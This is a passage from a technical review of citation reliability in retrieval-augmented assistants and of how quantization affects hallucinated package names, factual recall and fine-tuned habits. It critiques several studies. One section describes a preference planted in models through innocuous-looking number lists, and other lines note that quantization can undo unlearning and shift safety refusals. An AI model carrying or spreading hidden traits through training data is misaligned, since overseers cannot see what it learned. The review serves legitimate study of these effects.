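Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool added its citations in a second step and left out any that pointed to overruled cases. In one answer, the tool correctly cited a rule about courts' powers, then added an exception without a citation. The exception came from a Missouri case that a higher court had overruled on that point. If they are right, the filter removed the citation but kept the overruled exception, so the user had no link to check it.

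Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches on four datasets. ALCE is Gao and colleagues' collection of open questions, and LongBench-Cite contains questions about long documents. REASONS contains sentences from scientific papers that need their references restored, and FEVER contains short factual claims to check against evidence. Almost all the methods used the same model, Llama 3.1 8B.

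In the table, "plain" means ordinary retrieval with citations added either during writing or afterward. The advanced method for citing while writing makes the model reason step by step about the evidence. The advanced method for citing afterward repeatedly retrieves evidence, attaches citations and verifies them. Each arrow goes from the number for citing while writing to the number for citing afterward.

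| Dataset and method | Precision (%) | Coverage (%) | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE, plain | 42.2 → 44.1 | 34.0 → 62.0 | 6.5 → 9.1 |
| ALCE, advanced | 23.9 → 62.6 | 37.2 → 74.8 | 17.2 → 6.1 |
| LongBench-Cite, plain | 16.3 → 9.8 | 57.7 → 78.0 | 5.5 → 5.8 |
| LongBench-Cite, advanced | 15.5 → 43.5 | 65.2 → 78.2 | 17.5 → 9.7 |
| REASONS, plain | 26.8 → 26.9 | 80.2 → 81.4 | 4.1 → 10.1 |
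| REASONS, advanced | 24.4 → 24.1 | 97.0 → 98.9 | 9.6 → 6.6 |
| FEVER, plain | 78.1 → 71.7 | 70.2 → 75.4 | 3.0 → 2.8 |
| FEVER, advanced | 100 → 82.7 | 27.2 → 74.4 | 3.4 → 2.4 |

Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after writing the answer for most high-stakes uses, and citing while writing where precision matters most. The table supports the second recommendation mainly on FEVER. On ALCE, citing afterward was more precise with both methods. Citing afterward was also faster on all four datasets with the advanced methods, but slower on three of the four with plain retrieval.

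The case for citing afterward rests on coverage, which was higher in every row. Saxena and colleagues define coverage as the proportion of expected citations that appear in the answer. They define recall in nearly the same way, yet the two scores are far apart. On ALCE, for example, the advanced method for citing afterward had a coverage of 74.8% and a recall of 31.8%. Citing while writing had higher recall in six of the eight comparisons. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the coverage figures are a weak basis for choosing a design.

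Citing afterward also did better in their human evaluation, though by less. Two annotators from a university library checked 100 answers for each method on each dataset. The cited evidence supported every claim in 78% of the answers with citations added afterward and in 69% of the others. Citations that were fabricated or pointed outside the reference collection appeared in 37% of the first group and 41% of the second. These averages include methods without retrieval, so they probably overstate the errors of an assistant with a good search system.

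### Training a model to use the documents it receives

Fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts can teach it to guess. When each training example also includes the relevant documents, the model has less need to guess because it can find the answer in them, so this training might teach it to rely on documents. OpenScholar's low CiteVal score is not evidence against this, because the score measures references written from memory.

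In *Leveraging the Domain Adaptation of Retrieval Augmented Generation Models for Question Answering*, Rakin, Shibly and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of training on hotel customer service. They gave Lewis and colleagues' original RAG system 50,139 short passages from hotel conversations and reviews, and trained different parts of it on questions about those passages. In the most thorough version, they also updated the passage vectors during training.

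To test for hallucination, they altered passages to contain false or contradictory details, so that the system could not rely on memory, and wrote 90 questions about them. They added 10 questions that no passage covered. Annotators who didn't know which version had produced an answer judged whether the passages supported it, but the test didn't measure citation.

| Version | Unsupported or irrelevant answers (of 100) | Fully correct answers (of 100) | Ambiguous or incomplete answers (of 100) |
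|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 29 | 40 | 20 |
| Text generator and question encoder trained | 23 | 26 | 49 |
| Retriever adapted to hotel passages | 20 | 22 | 52 |
| Retriever and generator trained together, with passage vectors updated | 15 | 18 | 61 |

The paper's text gives an 11-point fall for the version with the adapted retriever, but its table of rates gives 9 points. With only 100 questions, the fall from 29 to 23 could easily be chance, while the fall to 15 probably isn't. But the number of fully correct answers also fell by more than half, and most of the supported answers from the adapted versions were vague or incomplete.

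Adaptation apparently did not help with the 10 questions that the collection doesn't cover, since Rakin and colleagues report hallucinated answers to all of them. If every version hallucinated on all 10, the most thoroughly trained one failed on only 5 of the other 90 questions, compared with 19 before adaptation. The training questions all came from passages in the collection, so the models had no examples of what to do when the collection has no answer.

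To create training data, Schimanski and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write scientific questions, source paragraphs and cited answers. Each example mixed zero to three relevant sources with three to six irrelevant ones. Every sentence of an answer had to end with exactly one citation, and the model had to say so if no source addressed the question.

Two filters then cut the 2,143 examples to 669. The first removed answers that cited an irrelevant source or failed to cite when a relevant one was present. The second removed answers with any sentence that its source didn't fully support. The second filter uses the same score as the later tests,

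$$\text{attributability} = \frac{|A_{\text{en}}|}{|A|}$$

where $A$ is the set of sentences in an answer and $A_{\text{en}}$ contains those that have a correctly written citation to a source that entails them. Two entailment models must both agree. The score resembles Gao and colleagues' citation recall but skips answers that cite nothing.

Before fine-tuning, Zephyr-7b-β scored 13% on new synthetic questions. After training on the 669 filtered examples, it scored 78% to 82%, depending on the number of epochs. With the same number of unfiltered examples, it scored only 48% to 62%, and adding more examples of the same quality made no significant difference. A company could probably afford this approach, since one training run took about an hour on one GPU.

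Part of the gain came from writing citations in the required format. Schimanski and colleagues therefore also scored only the correctly formatted sentences, and found that the sources supported more of those as well.

Real documents were much harder than synthetic ones. One test used company sustainability reports and another used reports from the UN's climate and biodiversity panels. The fine-tuned models reached about the level of GPT-3.5 on both, but on the panels' reports GPT-3.5 scored only 19% and GPT-4 28%. Those reports are full of citations to other works, which may have made it harder for the models to identify what to cite. An assistant that performs well on clean synthetic sources may therefore do badly on an organization's own files.

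The fine-tuned Llama-2-13b-chat also changed its response to the question about genetic drift, now answering that none of the sources addressed it. This kind of abstention may be easier to learn than abstention that depends on what the weights contain, because the model can determine from its input whether a relevant source is there. Schimanski and colleagues trained with QLoRA but did not compare it with 16-bit training. Compressing the retriever or the KV cache could have separate effects.

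A very small model can learn the wording of attribution more easily than the skill itself. In *Models for minimalist RAG*, Subramanian, Gungor and Elango (2026) used reinforcement learning to train B1ade-1B, a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights. They rewarded it only for resembling the reference answer, not for naming a source. On 6,345 questions with passages supplied, B1ade attributed its answer to a source 42.4% of the time, compared with 35.4% for the original Llama and 40.9% for Qwen 2.5, which has 1.5 billion weights.

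B1ade's attributions succeeded 67.9% of the time, compared with 72.4% for Llama and 81.9% for Qwen. Successful attributions made up 29% of all answers for B1ade and 34% for Qwen. B1ade made 446 more attributions than the original Llama, but only 201 more successful ones.

Subramanian and colleagues counted phrases such as "based on" and "according to" as citations, though only 2.8% of B1ade's answers named a particular passage. In one example, the supplied text stated that hemagglutinin is the influenza virus's main surface and attachment protein. B1ade answered "Based on the passage" but named neuraminidase, the other protein in the text. Qwen and the original Llama correctly named hemagglutinin without mentioning the passage.

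Subramanian and colleagues suggest that B1ade learned to attribute because doing so made its answers more accurate, but their other results don't fit this explanation well. In a separate test with a search system, training raised its faithfulness score from 0.639 to 0.681 but lowered its correctness score from 0.636 to 0.541. B1ade's average score also fell from 0.654 with five retrieved passages to 0.466 with ten. For an assistant this small, retrieving more passages may make answers worse, even when it is more likely to find the right document.

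## Invented package names and lost facts at 8 and 4 bits

None of the citation experiments described so far compared one model at several precisions. The closest substitute is a test of software package names, which, like paper titles, are exact strings that either exist or don't. In that test, rounding to 8 bits made little difference, but at 4 bits most of the models invented a larger share of the package names they gave. Studies of factual recall also find little change at 8 bits and some loss at 4 bits, though for models with 7 billion weights or more the loss is usually only a few percentage points.

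### Five models asked to install packages

Programmers often ask a model for the command that installs a package. If the model invents the package name, the command normally fails. The greater danger is that an attacker registers the invented name and publishes malicious code under it. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a new threat to software supply chains.

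Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Secure or Suspect?*, tested five sizes of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open model, from 0.5 to 14 billion weights. They asked for commands in the programming language Go, where a package's name is usually a web address such as `github.com/owner/project`. The prompts came from three places: 5,435 questions on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, 974 exercises from a Python collection called MBPP, reworded to suit any language, and 1,746 descriptions of packages on a public list of Go software. For each model and prompt set, they calculated

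$$\text{package hallucination rate} = \frac{|H|}{|G|}$$

where $G$ is the set of all package names the model gave and $H$ the set of those that don't exist. The rate ignores whether an existing package does what the user wanted, so it corresponds to fabricated citations and not to misattributions.

The table gives the rates in percent, in the order full precision → 8 bits → 4 bits. Dashes mark omitted rates.

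| Model | Stack Overflow | MBPP | Package descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 40.60 → 43.04 → 96.11 | 53.58 → 49.21 → 98.78 | 50.84 → 52.40 → – |
| 1.5B | 46.17 → 44.16 → 62.93 | 46.43 → 49.77 → 58.76 | 45.79 → 47.29 → 64.60 |
| 3B | 33.33 → 0 → 92.09 | – → 0 → 97.60 | – → 78.89 → 87.74 |
| 7B | 34.00 → 34.06 → 10.21 | – → 69.59 → 80.16 | – → 50.76 → 60.11 |
| 14B | 30.5 → 29.24 → 37.10 | – → 50.00 → 71.43 | – → 48.27 → 59.37 |

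Haque and colleagues conclude that quantization "consistently increases package hallucination", but the table doesn't support this at 8 bits. The 3B model's rates are too erratic to use, probably because it gave so few names (only 90 for all 1,746 package descriptions at 8 bits). For the other models, the rate rose in five of the eight comparisons between full precision and 8 bits, fell in three, and never changed by more than 4.4 points. In their discussion section, Haque and colleagues call the effect of 8-bit quantization negligible and recommend using it.

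The evidence against 4 bits is stronger. With the 3B model again excluded, the rate was higher at 4 bits than at 8 in ten of the eleven comparisons. In the other, the 7B model's rate on Stack Overflow questions fell from 34% at 8 bits to 10% at 4 bits.

This fall looks less impressive because the 7B model also gave far fewer names, 4,185 at full precision and 1,655 at 4 bits. Invented names fell from about 1,420 to 170, but real ones also fell, from about 2,760 to 1,490. The 4-bit model may have named a package only when the choice was easy, or it may often have failed to write a usable command. The share of real packages with a known security flaw rose from 12.9% to 19.6%, which would fit a shift toward older and more popular packages, though nobody checked this.

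The 1.5B model also gave far fewer names at 4 bits, so it invented only about half as many as before, even though its rate of invention rose. The damage is clearest in the 0.5B model, which gave nearly as many names at 4 bits as at full precision, but the number of real ones fell from about 5,200 to 330.

Pooling all the names also lets a few prompts with long lists dominate the rate. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports both the pooled rate and the average over prompts for unquantized models. For Python packages from a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion weights, the pooled rate was 35.6% and the average over prompts was 20.7%.

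The test for whether a package exists is also weak. Haque and colleagues requested each web address and counted the package as real if the address responded. They acknowledge that Go can sometimes download a package from an address that doesn't respond. The test could also count a package as real when it isn't a Go package, since a GitHub page for a project in another language would pass. It accepted the placeholder "your package name" as well.

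Many of the strings that failed the test weren't package addresses. For the 4-bit 1.5B model on Stack Overflow questions, about 4,750 strings counted as invented, of which 1,372 were file paths and 961 were other text that wasn't a web address. A file path can be correct in a Go command, because programmers install their own code that way. In many of these cases the model may have given the wrong kind of output for the task, but it did not invent a plausible package, which is the error most like a fabricated citation.

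Haque and colleagues tested five models from one family and used a single quantization library, bitsandbytes. The results may not hold for GPTQ, AWQ or the llama.cpp formats. A careful repeat of the study would run the install commands, report the number of prompts without a usable answer, and test more than one quantization method.

### How a small error can change a name

Suppose a programmer asks for a package that resizes images, and the model has reached the token where a real name and a false one first differ. The model scores each candidate, and a higher score means a higher probability. The scores below are made up. In both cases, rounding lowers the real name's score by 0.15 and raises the false name's by 0.15.

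| Package | Score of real name | Score of false name | Lead of real name | Probability of real name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, before rounding | 9.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 98.2% |
| Well known, after rounding | 8.85 | 5.15 | 3.70 | 97.6% |
| Obscure, before rounding | 6.20 | 6.00 | 0.20 | 55.0% |
| Obscure, after rounding | 6.05 | 6.15 | −0.10 | 47.5% |

If the real name and the false one are the only candidates, a logit lead of $m$ gives the real name a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$. After rounding, software that always picks the most likely token still names the well-known package correctly but now gives a false name for the obscure one.

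The obscure name scores only slightly higher than similar names because training has seldom raised its score. This margin can range from almost nothing for a name that appears twice in the training text to a large gap for one that appears thousands of times.

Rounding reverses a choice when it moves the two scores toward each other by more than the lead. Suppose the change in the lead is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. Rounding would then reverse a lead of 0.2 about 25% of the time and a lead of 4 almost never. The 8-bit step in the first section was about 18 times smaller than the 4-bit step. If the errors in the scores shrink in proportion, 8-bit rounding would almost never reverse even the lead of 0.2.

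Random errors can also turn a wrong name into a right one, so a quantized model may occasionally do better than the original. But a real name usually has many false alternatives. With ten false names, each 0.2 behind and with independent errors, at least one would end up ahead of the real name about 70% of the time. Errors can also occur at any of the several tokens in a name. If rounding adds a 1% chance of error at each of eight tokens, it makes the name wrong in about 8% of cases.

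Evidence from a larger model fits part of this account. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) reports a test of Gemma-4-31B, a Google model with 31 billion weights, on telecom tasks that involved calling software tools. Calls to tools it didn't have rose from 649 at 16 bits to 1,646 at 4 bits. Only 3 of the 1,646 used a name the 16-bit model had never invented. Rounding made the model choose false names that were already strong candidates, as one would expect if close choices are the vulnerable ones.

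In the same test, the rate of invented calls rose by about 17.6 points on average, and the rise did not depend on how often the 16-bit model had made this error on a task. This fits less well with the idea that only close choices are at risk. If that were so, one might expect little change on tasks where the 16-bit model almost never invented a call.

The errors may not be random either. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites a study of sixteen models in which Wu and colleagues found that quantization shrinks the margins between options instead of adding random noise. Smaller margins would cause more errors in software that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, as many chat assistants do, although shrinking alone would not put a false name ahead of a real one.

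### Which facts models lose

*Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested recall more directly with 9,696 questions about facts such as the head of a company or a person's mother. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with AWQ used at 4 bits.

| Model | Full precision | bitsandbytes, 8 bits | GPTQ, 8 bits | bitsandbytes, 4 bits | GPTQ, 4 bits | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
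| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.25 | 63.01 | 63.22 | 60.72 | 60.10 | 60.60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.08 | 73.06 | 73.03 | 70.33 | 25.20 | 70.61 |
| Llama3-8B | 77.62 | 76.95 | – | 72.19 | 71.39 | 71.83 |

The paper labels Llama's GPTQ result as 8-bit, but the only GPTQ version of Llama in its model list is 4-bit, so the table lists the result under 4-bit.

At 8 bits, no model lost more than 0.7 points. At 4 bits, Llama lost 5.4 to 6.2 points and the Qwen models mostly lost about 3. The exception was the 14B model, which fell to 25.20% with GPTQ. This was probably a fault in one file or one run, because the GPTQ version scored close to the original when Wang and colleagues tested its recall with different questions. It scored 32% on one kind of fact and 45% on another, compared with 35% and 40% for the original.

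Wang and colleagues also conclude that smaller models within a family lose more, but these figures don't show it. With bitsandbytes at 4 bits, the 7B model lost 2.5 points and the 14B model lost 2.8.

The losses varied a lot between kinds of fact. These are some of the results for Qwen, from full precision to 4 bits with bitsandbytes:

| Fact asked for | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-14B (%) |
|---|---|---|
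| A country's capital | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| A company's chief executive | 49 → 39 | 58 → 54 |
| A person's father | 45 → 39 | 63 → 56 |
| A person's mother | 39 → 32 | 59 → 49 |
| The instrument a person plays | 44 → 46 | 67 → 61 |
| What a Pokémon evolves into | 100 → 89 | 100 → 100 |

Wang and colleagues observe that models tended to lose most where their recall was already imperfect. This agrees with the idea that less familiar facts have smaller leads, since capitals appear in far more texts than the names of people's mothers. But the pattern is loose, as the 7B model recalled every Pokémon evolution in the test before quantization and still lost 11 points. The study also didn't count how often each fact appears in the training text, so it tested rarity only indirectly.

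Wang and colleagues also scored each neuron, a single unit within a layer, by how much it raised the log probability of the correct answer. After quantization, these contributions fell most in the last layers of Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama they fell in the middle and later layers but rose in the final ones. A lower contribution to the correct answer would reduce that answer's lead over the wrong ones, but the scores don't include the wrong answers, so they can't show that the lead shrank. The analysis covered only four kinds of fact, which the researchers chose because recall had dropped noticeably.

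A second study of neurons, *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025), found little damage. Rounding did not increase the number of "dead" neurons, whose output stays near zero for every input. In the first layer of Microsoft's Phi-2, for example, 21.5% of neurons were dead at 16, 8 and 4 bits alike.

Singh and Sajjad also measured confidence, the average probability that a model gives to its chosen answer. It was usually slightly lower at 4 bits, which is compatible with smaller leads over other answers. It fell further in a few cases, including a 13% drop for Llama-2-7B when judging whether comments were toxic. But every task required a one-word answer, often from a choice of two, and choosing between "True" and "False" requires much less recall than reproducing a title.

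### A test that counts legal concepts

Questions about known facts can miss changes in what a model brings up unprompted, so in *DecompressionLM* (2026), Hong and You asked two models to list concepts from US law. They counted the distinct concepts in 8,192 short samples from each version of each model.

| Version | Concepts from Qwen2.5-7B | Concepts from Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 384 | 5,259 |
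| GPTQ, 8 bits | 371 | 5,241 |
| bitsandbytes, 4 bits | 335 | 4,029 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 1,052 | 6,878 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 55 | 1,502 |

The 8-bit models again closely matched the originals. The increase with AWQ is surprising, because rounding can't add legal knowledge to a model. Much of the increase for Qwen came from longer output. Per 10,000 tokens, the AWQ version gave 81 concepts and the original 73. This comparison slightly disadvantages AWQ, since new concepts become harder to find as a list grows. For Llama the figures were 528 and 412, so longer output doesn't explain the whole increase.

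Hong and You suggest that AWQ makes less common concepts easier to reach. A model with flatter probabilities would produce more variety but also more errors. They checked concepts against a database of US court documents and found that 27.8% appeared in none of the documents. But that check compared 21 different models rather than one model at several precisions, so it doesn't show whether AWQ's extra concepts were real.

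GPTQ at 4 bits did badly in both models, and its Llama version seems to have been broken. Hong and You measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. It was about 2.5 for the other versions of Llama and around 100,000 for this one. Perplexity therefore clearly shows the collapse, although they describe it as invisible to perplexity. Like Wang and colleagues' failed 14B model, this result is a reason to test a quantized file before using it, but it is weak evidence about 4-bit rounding in general.

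### How many facts fit in a weight

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much knowledge a model can hold. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly how much information the biographies contained. For example, naming one of 200 possible birth cities takes $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits. A person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer together take about 47 bits.

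After seeing each fact 1,000 times, the models held about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. After seeing each fact 100 times, they held about 1 bit, so they stored rarer facts less completely. Rounding the models trained on 1,000 repetitions to 8 bits with GPTQ did not reduce their capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per weight. If these figures hold for a model with 7 billion weights, it could store the details of about 300 million people at 8 bits and 105 million at 4 bits.

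This would matter to anyone choosing a model for a fixed amount of memory. Not counting the quantization scales, a 7-billion-weight model at 8 bits and a 14-billion-weight model at 4 bits both take up 7 GB. By Allen-Zhu and Li's figures, the 8-bit model could hold 14 billion bits of knowledge and the 4-bit model 9.8 billion.

Ordinary models don't seem to lose two-thirds of their knowledge. Wang and colleagues' models mostly lost between 2 and 6 points of accuracy. One likely reason for the difference is that Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models to store as much knowledge as they could hold, while an ordinary model may have spare capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried only one quantization package, and they suggest that a good 4-bit model may need training that accounts for the rounding.

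Estimates of the limit vary as well. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per weight. Since a 4-bit weight can hold at most 4 bits, a model near that limit would have almost no spare capacity at 4 bits.

The capacity result is mainly a reason for caution about training a small domain assistant on a great many obscure facts. Training on repeated synthetic text, as *Cite Pretrain* does to teach document titles, might bring a small model closer to its capacity limit. Nobody has tested whether rounding such a model to 4 bits then makes it lose more facts.

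### What broad benchmarks show

Large benchmark studies are more reassuring. In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024), Kurtić, Marques and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations on versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. On a standard set of knowledge and reasoning tests, the 8-bit models kept 99.75% of the original scores on average and the 4-bit models kept 99.36%. The weakest result was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. At 4 bits, the smallest model scored 52.8 on it, down from 54.5, or 96.9% of its original score.

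Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, included smaller models and found much larger losses among them. The table gives average scores on six tests.

| Model | 16 bits | FP8 | GPTQ, 4 bits | AWQ, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.81 | 47.74 | 37.67 | 42.09 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.45 | 61.10 | 59.64 | 59.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.23 | 69.36 | 66.91–67.97 | 67.42 |
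| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.76 | 78.55 | 78.51–78.54 | 78.70 |

The 1B model lost 6 to 10 points at 4 bits, while the 70B model lost less than 0.3. This is consistent with the severe damage to Qwen 0.5B in the package test. A larger model at 4 bits was generally better than a smaller one at 16 bits. Llama-2-13B at 4 bits needs 6.5 GB and scored 52% to 54% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, while Llama-2-7B at 16 bits needs 14 GB and scored 47%. The capacity figures would therefore be a poor guide to choosing between these two.

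A quantized model's accuracy depends on the quantization settings as well as the number of bits. Lee and colleagues found that one 8-bit method, SmoothQuant, cut the 405B model's average on a harder group of tests from 47.7 to 35.6. Kurtić and colleagues lost less than a point on a similar group with a carefully tuned 8-bit integer version. At 4 bits, Lee and colleagues generally prefer AWQ, while Kurtić and colleagues found GPTQ better on open-ended tasks and attribute earlier results to poor settings. An organization that downloads a ready-made 4-bit file often can't tell how carefully someone prepared it.

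These benchmarks also put little weight on exact names. A multiple-choice question lists the right answer among the options, so the model only has to recognize it. Kurtić and colleagues' comparison of free text is more relevant to citations. They gave the original and quantized models the same prompts and always chose the most likely token, so any difference came from quantization, not chance. For the 8B model, the average score for shared words was only 0.62 on a scale where identical texts score 1, while the score for similar meaning was 0.95. Changes in wording usually make a reference wrong, even though most answers can be reworded and stay correct.

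## What rounding does to behavior learned in fine-tuning

None of the precision tests so far used a fine-tuned assistant. Organizations often fine-tune a model to add habits, such as putting a source number after each statement or abstaining when the documents hold no answer. These habits come from small changes to the weights, so 4-bit rounding could plausibly damage them more than the base model's abilities. The evidence suggests that 8-bit rounding barely affects them. At 4 bits, habits shown openly in the training examples seem to survive fairly well, but exact strings learned in fine-tuning can disappear completely.

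KIEFERSA used LoRA to fine-tune *Sophea RAG Nemo3*, a Greek and English assistant with 30 billion weights. In a test with 800 questions on energy, finance, law and medicine, the fine-tuning raised the share of answers that cited a correct document from 40.0% to 60.1%. It also raised abstention on the 187 unanswerable questions from 8.6% to 80.2%. If rounding erased the LoRA update, the assistant would again answer about nine in ten of those unanswerable questions. KIEFERSA gives no results below 16 bits.

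### Small changes between the levels

In the first section's example, the 4-bit levels were 0.01 apart. Suppose fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.0312 to 0.0331. Both values round to 0.03 at 4 bits, so the change disappears. At 8 bits the levels are about 0.00055 apart. The change is more than three times that gap, so most of it is kept.

Fine-tuning can survive 4-bit rounding even when it moves each weight by less than the gap between rounding levels. If the levels are 0.01 apart, a weight that moves from 0.0340 to 0.0359 goes from 0.03 to 0.04 after rounding, a jump about five times as large as the real change. If the weights are spread evenly between levels and each moves by 0.0019, then 0.0019/0.01, or 19%, cross to the next level. The average change after rounding is therefore 0.19 × 0.01 = 0.0019, the same as before rounding.

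Rounding adds noise of up to 0.005 in either direction to each weight, with a standard deviation of $0.01/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.0029. That is larger than the change from fine-tuning, but much of the noise cancels when a layer adds up thousands of weights. Suppose a layer adds 4,096 weights, each multiplied by an input of 1, and fine-tuning has raised every weight by 0.0019. The total rises by 7.8, while independent rounding errors would typically shift it by 64 × 0.0029, or about 0.19.

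Real updates can be much smaller. *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal* (Kapelinski and Kreutz, 2026) measured a typical LoRA change of about 0.00016 per weight. In the same example, a change of that size would raise the total by 0.66, which is only 3.5 times the noise.

By this arithmetic, 8-bit rounding should hardly affect a fine-tuned habit. At 4 bits the habit should survive on average, but an answer that the model only narrowly prefers could change. The arithmetic doesn't measure how narrow the margins are when a model cites or abstains, and it assumes independent errors and evenly spread weights.

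Weights are not evenly spread if the starting model already sits on 4-bit levels, as with the largest matrices in OpenAI's gpt-oss models. A weight of exactly 0.03 has to move by 0.005 to round to another level, so rounding again after merging a change of 0.0019 always erases the change. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) reports such losses for small LoRA updates merged into a model and rounded to its release format. In two cases, only 7% and 9% of the update's size remained. The starting weights probably sat on the levels already, because with evenly spread weights a few big jumps would have made the rounded change larger than the original by this measure. When the starting weights do sit on the levels, the training loss can keep improving while the released weights stay the same. Keeping the adapter in a separate 16-bit file avoids the problem.

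Rounding has also undone fine-tuning meant to remove knowledge from a model. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) attributes this to updates too small to change the weights' values after rounding to 4 bits.

### A preference that rose or fell with the rounding method

In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) tested how well a fine-tuned preference survives rounding. They instructed a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer pandas and had it continue lists of numbers, then used LoRA to fine-tune fresh copies on those lists. The lists never mention animals, but the new copies still learned the preference, an effect called subliminal learning. Other copies learned it from ordinary text that mentions pandas. They trained a control group on number lists from a model without the preference.

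The table gives the average probability that a model names the panda as its favorite animal. HQQ (half-quadratic quantization) needs no calibration data.

| How the model learned the preference | 16 bits | HQQ, 8 bits | HQQ, 4 bits | NF4, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From number lists | 54% | 57% | 64% | 29% |
| From text that mentions pandas | 51% | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Controls | 17% | 17% | 17% | 18% |

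The two 4-bit methods made errors of nearly the same size, yet HQQ strengthened the preference learned from numbers and NF4 removed most of it. Both also preserved more than 99% of the fine-tuning change by the measure

$$\frac{\langle d_Q,\, d\rangle}{\langle d,\, d\rangle}$$

where $d$ is the list of changes that fine-tuning made to the weights, and $d_Q$ is the difference between the fine-tuned and original models after rounding both. This is less reassuring than it sounds. The measure captures how much of the change survives in its original direction and ignores noise in every other direction. It would be about 100% in the example with 19% of weights crossing, however much the noise disturbed the model's answers.

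Masud and Shefa tested whether the placement of rounding errors matters by shuffling HQQ's 4-bit errors among the weights in each group of 64. Across four shuffles, the panda probability ranged from 25% to 77% in the models trained on numbers and from 38% to 50% in the models trained on text. Rounding errors of the same size can therefore have quite different effects depending on which weights they fall on.

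A domain assistant learns to cite from examples that contain citations, so the models trained on text are the better guide to how it would behave. Their preference hardly changed under either quantization method. But they reached it after only 9 training steps, compared with 342 for the models trained on numbers, and Masud and Shefa acknowledge that smaller weight changes, rather than the kind of training, could explain the greater stability. A real assistant usually trains for far more than 9 steps. The experiment also tested only one preference in one model, and a one-word answer is much simpler than a cited paragraph.

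Refusing harmful requests is another behavior that developers add after the original training, and it is closer to abstention. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* tested three small chat models and found two shifts in refusal at 4 bits, one toward more refusal and one toward less. Neither the number of bits per weight nor the probability that a model gave to ordinary text predicted which versions would shift. A 4-bit assistant might similarly abstain more or less often than the original.

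### Citation scores at several precisions

The assistant closest to a direct test is lewisdog's *lfm2.5-350m-cogs-ask-GGUF*, a fine-tuned model with 350 million weights that answers questions from a collection of notes and names a note after each statement. The developer offers 16-bit (F16), 8-bit (Q8_0) and 4-bit (Q4_K_M) versions, which would make a good comparison, but gives only one set of citation and abstention scores in the model card and doesn't state which version produced them.

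| Notes | Valid citations | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 89% | 6 of 11 |
| Not seen in training | 58% | 3 of 5 |

The card's only result covering every precision is for a different task, splitting a question into smaller ones for the search. The developer calls performance on this task flawless in all versions, but recommends the 379 MB Q8_0 file over the 229 MB Q4_K_M file. The recommendation may reflect worse citations at 4 bits, or just caution.

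Even separate scores for each version would be weak evidence, because there were so few abstention questions. A score of 6 out of 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 83%. Adding about 570 training examples written by a stronger model raised valid citations on unseen notes from 38% to 58%, so the training data clearly mattered. The developer considers abstention unreliable enough that another part of the system should decide whether a question is answerable.

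The only figure comparing citations before and after rounding comes from a banking assistant. In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B with LoRA and then quantized its weights to 4 bits, which shrank it from 24 GB to 8.4 GB. They report that the quantized model kept "over 99%" of its citation quality. This score, from 0 to 100, combines faithfulness with the relevance and use of sources, and is different from citation precision or recall.

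The fine-tuned model scored 73.1 on 258 banking questions, so a loss of 1% would be about 0.7 points. A different set of questions could easily change the score by more than that. The result suggests that 4-bit rounding caused no collapse in a 12-billion-weight model that cites documents in its input. But the company that built the assistant measured this itself and does not give the two scores used to calculate the percentage.

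The figure is also weak evidence of whether behavior added by fine-tuning is fragile, because Gemma scored 80.2 before any fine-tuning. Katerenchuk and colleagues attribute this higher score to Gemma's tendency to cite many passages, whether or not they are relevant. Abstention is the behavior that fine-tuning clearly strengthened, from 4.3% of the questions to 12.0%, but the paper doesn't report how rounding affected it.

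There seem to be no other published measurements of this kind. Stratosphere Linux IPS's *Quantization and Deployment for Finetuned Models* compares a fine-tuned model at several precisions on 47 security incidents and ranks Q8_0 best among the quantized versions, but it tests summaries rather than citations. A useful experiment would need only one assistant, a few hundred answerable and unanswerable questions, and the same citation check at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

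### Memorized records at 4 bits

Kapelinski and Kreutz studied how well fine-tuned models reproduce exact strings. They treated reproducing a training record as a privacy failure, but the task resembles naming a document's identifier from memory. They fine-tuned five small models on 3,000 emails from the energy company Enron, mixed with 100 invented business emails. Each invented email contained a random ten-character reference number and appeared between 3 and 100 times in the training data. They then gave a model the text leading up to the number and counted a success if it produced all ten characters.

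The table gives the percentage of numbers reproduced. Dashes mark untested versions.

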